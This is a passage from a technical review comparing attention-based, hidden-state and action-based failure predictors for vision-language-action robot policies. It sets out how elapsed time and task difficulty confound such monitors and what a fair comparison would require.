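The monitor uses these costs to calculate how far the rollout has strayed from the reference and whether it has gone through the whole sequence. It stops the robot when either score stays above its limit for three seconds. Darwish and colleagues set the limits using only successful rollouts, aiming for false stops in 5% of them.

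Each policy received 130 reworded instructions, and the same stopping rule was applied to several other signals from the same rollouts. The table shows the percentage of failures detected using each signal when 3 to 5% of successful rollouts were stopped by mistake.

| Signal | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAM | 87 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
| Attention share of the named objects | 51 | 53 | 40 | 82 |
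| Probe on hidden states | 73 | 100 | 80 | 82 |
| Robot's actions, with time warping | 72 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| *Number of failures* | *67* | *15* | *25* | *11* |

OGAM predicted errors better than the hidden-state probe on three policies and worse on the fourth. On every policy, OGAM's results differed from those of the plain attention share by at least as much as they differed from the probe's. How researchers process a signal can therefore matter as much as whether it comes from attention or hidden states. Predicting errors from the robot's actions, which requires no access to the policy's internals, worked about as well as the probe or better on three of the four policies.

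The comparison between OGAM and the probe was uneven because each had information the other lacked. The probe learned from labelled failures, though none of its training data came from the task it was tested on. OGAM used no failures, but it had a successful rollout of each task and the average scores of that task's other successes. The samples were also small, and for π0.5 the difference between 100% and 82% is two rollouts.

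Attention may give an early warning of failure in π0.5. Park and colleagues recorded their target-following head in 80 long episodes, of which 36 failed. Attention on the target, relative to its visible area, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.70 over whole episodes and 0.89 over the early part. Early attention on the destination was almost useless, at 0.55. However, the early part ended when the robot first picked up an object or after a third of the episode, whichever came first. A live monitor couldn't use the one-third cutoff, because an episode's length isn't known until it ends. The rule also allows a longer measurement period for long failed episodes.

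### Elapsed time and task difficulty

Simulators usually end a rollout when the task succeeds and let failures run to a time limit. An alarm that goes off at step $\tau$, whatever the robot is doing, can then look like a good failure detector. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, is

$$\tfrac12\big[\Pr(T_F > \tau) + \Pr(T_S \le \tau)\big] ,$$

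where $T_F$ and $T_S$ are the lengths of failed and successful rollouts. If every failure lasts 520 steps and 95% of successes finish by step 400, an alarm at step 400 scores 0.975.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a clock against published monitors. On PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a block into place, the clock scored 0.971 and the monitor FIPER scored 0.712. The researchers also ran GR00T N1.7 for 816 new episodes and changed only the rule for ending them. The clock scored 0.500 when every episode had the same length and 0.965 when episodes stopped at success.

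The same effect can make a signal from inside the policy look perfect. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) added noise to OpenVLA-OFT's hidden states and measured how much its actions changed. The largest change in an episode predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000, but so did the number of times the policy had planned a movement. When the researchers used only the first five planning steps of every episode, the score for the noise test fell to 0.539. (Only 14 of the 500 episodes failed, so this second figure is uncertain.)

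OGAM does not compare its method with a clock that stops every run at a fixed time. All of its failures ran to the 20-second limit, so a clock set late enough would catch every failure and falsely stop only the slowest successes. The detection rates are therefore less informative than the stopping times, which had medians of 5.0 to 11.5 seconds. To show that attention adds information beyond elapsed time, one would have to compare these times with those of a clock that makes equally few false stops.

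In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) blocked part of the camera's view and trained a probe on OpenVLA's layer 16 to recognise the steps shortly before failure. The probe's AUROC within failed rollouts was 0.972, but those steps tend to come late in a rollout, so elapsed time could explain much of this result too. The same probe scored 0.689 on failures caused by a shaking camera.

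Cutting all rollouts of a task to the same length removes the advantage of predicting failure from elapsed time, but tasks still differ in difficulty. *EgoOddball* did this with 500 LIBERO episodes released with SAFE, another failure detector. A baseline that used only the task's identity reached an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.634 for a score based on the policy's token probabilities.

### What a fair comparison needs

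None of these studies is a fair test of hidden states against attention. Such a test would need the following.

- Both signals should come from the same rollouts, with the same definition of failure. OGAM's 87% on LIBERO-Goal and the AUROC of 0.81 on LIBERO-Long measure different things on different tasks, so they don't rank the two methods.
- They should come from the same layers and tokens. Layer-0 image states, for example, reflect very little of the policy's processing, while attention in a middle layer reflects much more.
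- The researchers should train the same kind of classifier on each signal, with a similar number of inputs. A single attention share is no match for thousands of hidden-state values, although with few failures the larger input is also easier to overfit.
- Some tasks should be kept entirely for testing, so that recognising a difficult task does not help.
- Both classifiers should have to beat a baseline that knows the task and the time step. At each moment, the comparison should include only episodes that are still running.

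Comparing hidden states and attention weights as predictors of errors would measure how easily a classifier can use each signal. A layer computes its attention weights from the hidden states that enter it, so the complete set of hidden states contains all their information. Attention weights could still predict errors better in practice, because researchers usually average hidden states over tokens, which discards the link between particular words and image patches.

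Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, met several of these conditions for hidden states, though they did not test attention. They trained linear probes on frames from 1,400 successful and failed LIBERO-Goal rollouts. The label was $0.99^{\,T-1-t}$ at step $t$ of a successful rollout of length $T$, and 0 throughout a failed one. They then compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step. The π0.5 probe gave the higher score to the correct frame in about 92% of pairs, so task difficulty and elapsed time cannot explain its success. (Their shuffled control randomly swapped which frame counted as correct, so any probe would have scored about 50% on it.)

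### Why a failure predictor need not know the goal

In the same study, probes on the policies' hidden states did barely better than probes on those of general image models. On tasks left out of training, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.55 for both π0.5 and OpenVLA and 0.51 for both DINOv2 and CLIP. DINOv2 receives no instruction, so a picture of a bowl lying on its side may be enough to predict failure, whether or not the policy represents the bowl as its target.

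Rogers and colleagues' result has a similar limit. OpenVLA's image tokens cannot attend to the instruction, so their predictor had no information about the goal beyond what could be inferred from the scene. Yang and Mokalla's best signal concerned the direction of movement, which could become uncertain when the arm hesitates or gets stuck for any reason.

OGAM compares attention on named and unnamed objects, but it gets the names from the instruction and the objects' outlines from the simulator. It could therefore detect attention to the wrong object even if the policy had no representation of the right one. In most of the failures it missed, the robot attended to the correct object but failed to carry out the movement.

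Darwish and colleagues also gave OpenVLA 87 new instructions, such as "put the rack in the stove", many of them impossible. The model followed none of them, but in 23 episodes the arm engaged with an object the instruction named. Early in those episodes, the named object's median share of attention was 0.26, compared with 0.06 in the other episodes. Here attention helped predict which object the arm would approach.

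A better test of whether a predictor uses the goal would compare failures and successes with similar movements. When Jiang and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, π0.5 often still put the original object in the basket. These rollouts fail the new instruction but should look much like successes at the old one. An experimenter could train one classifier on hidden states and another on attention, both from other scenes, then test whether each can distinguish these failures from equally smooth successes under the original instruction. A classifier that relies on hesitation, dropped objects or elapsed time should do no better than chance.
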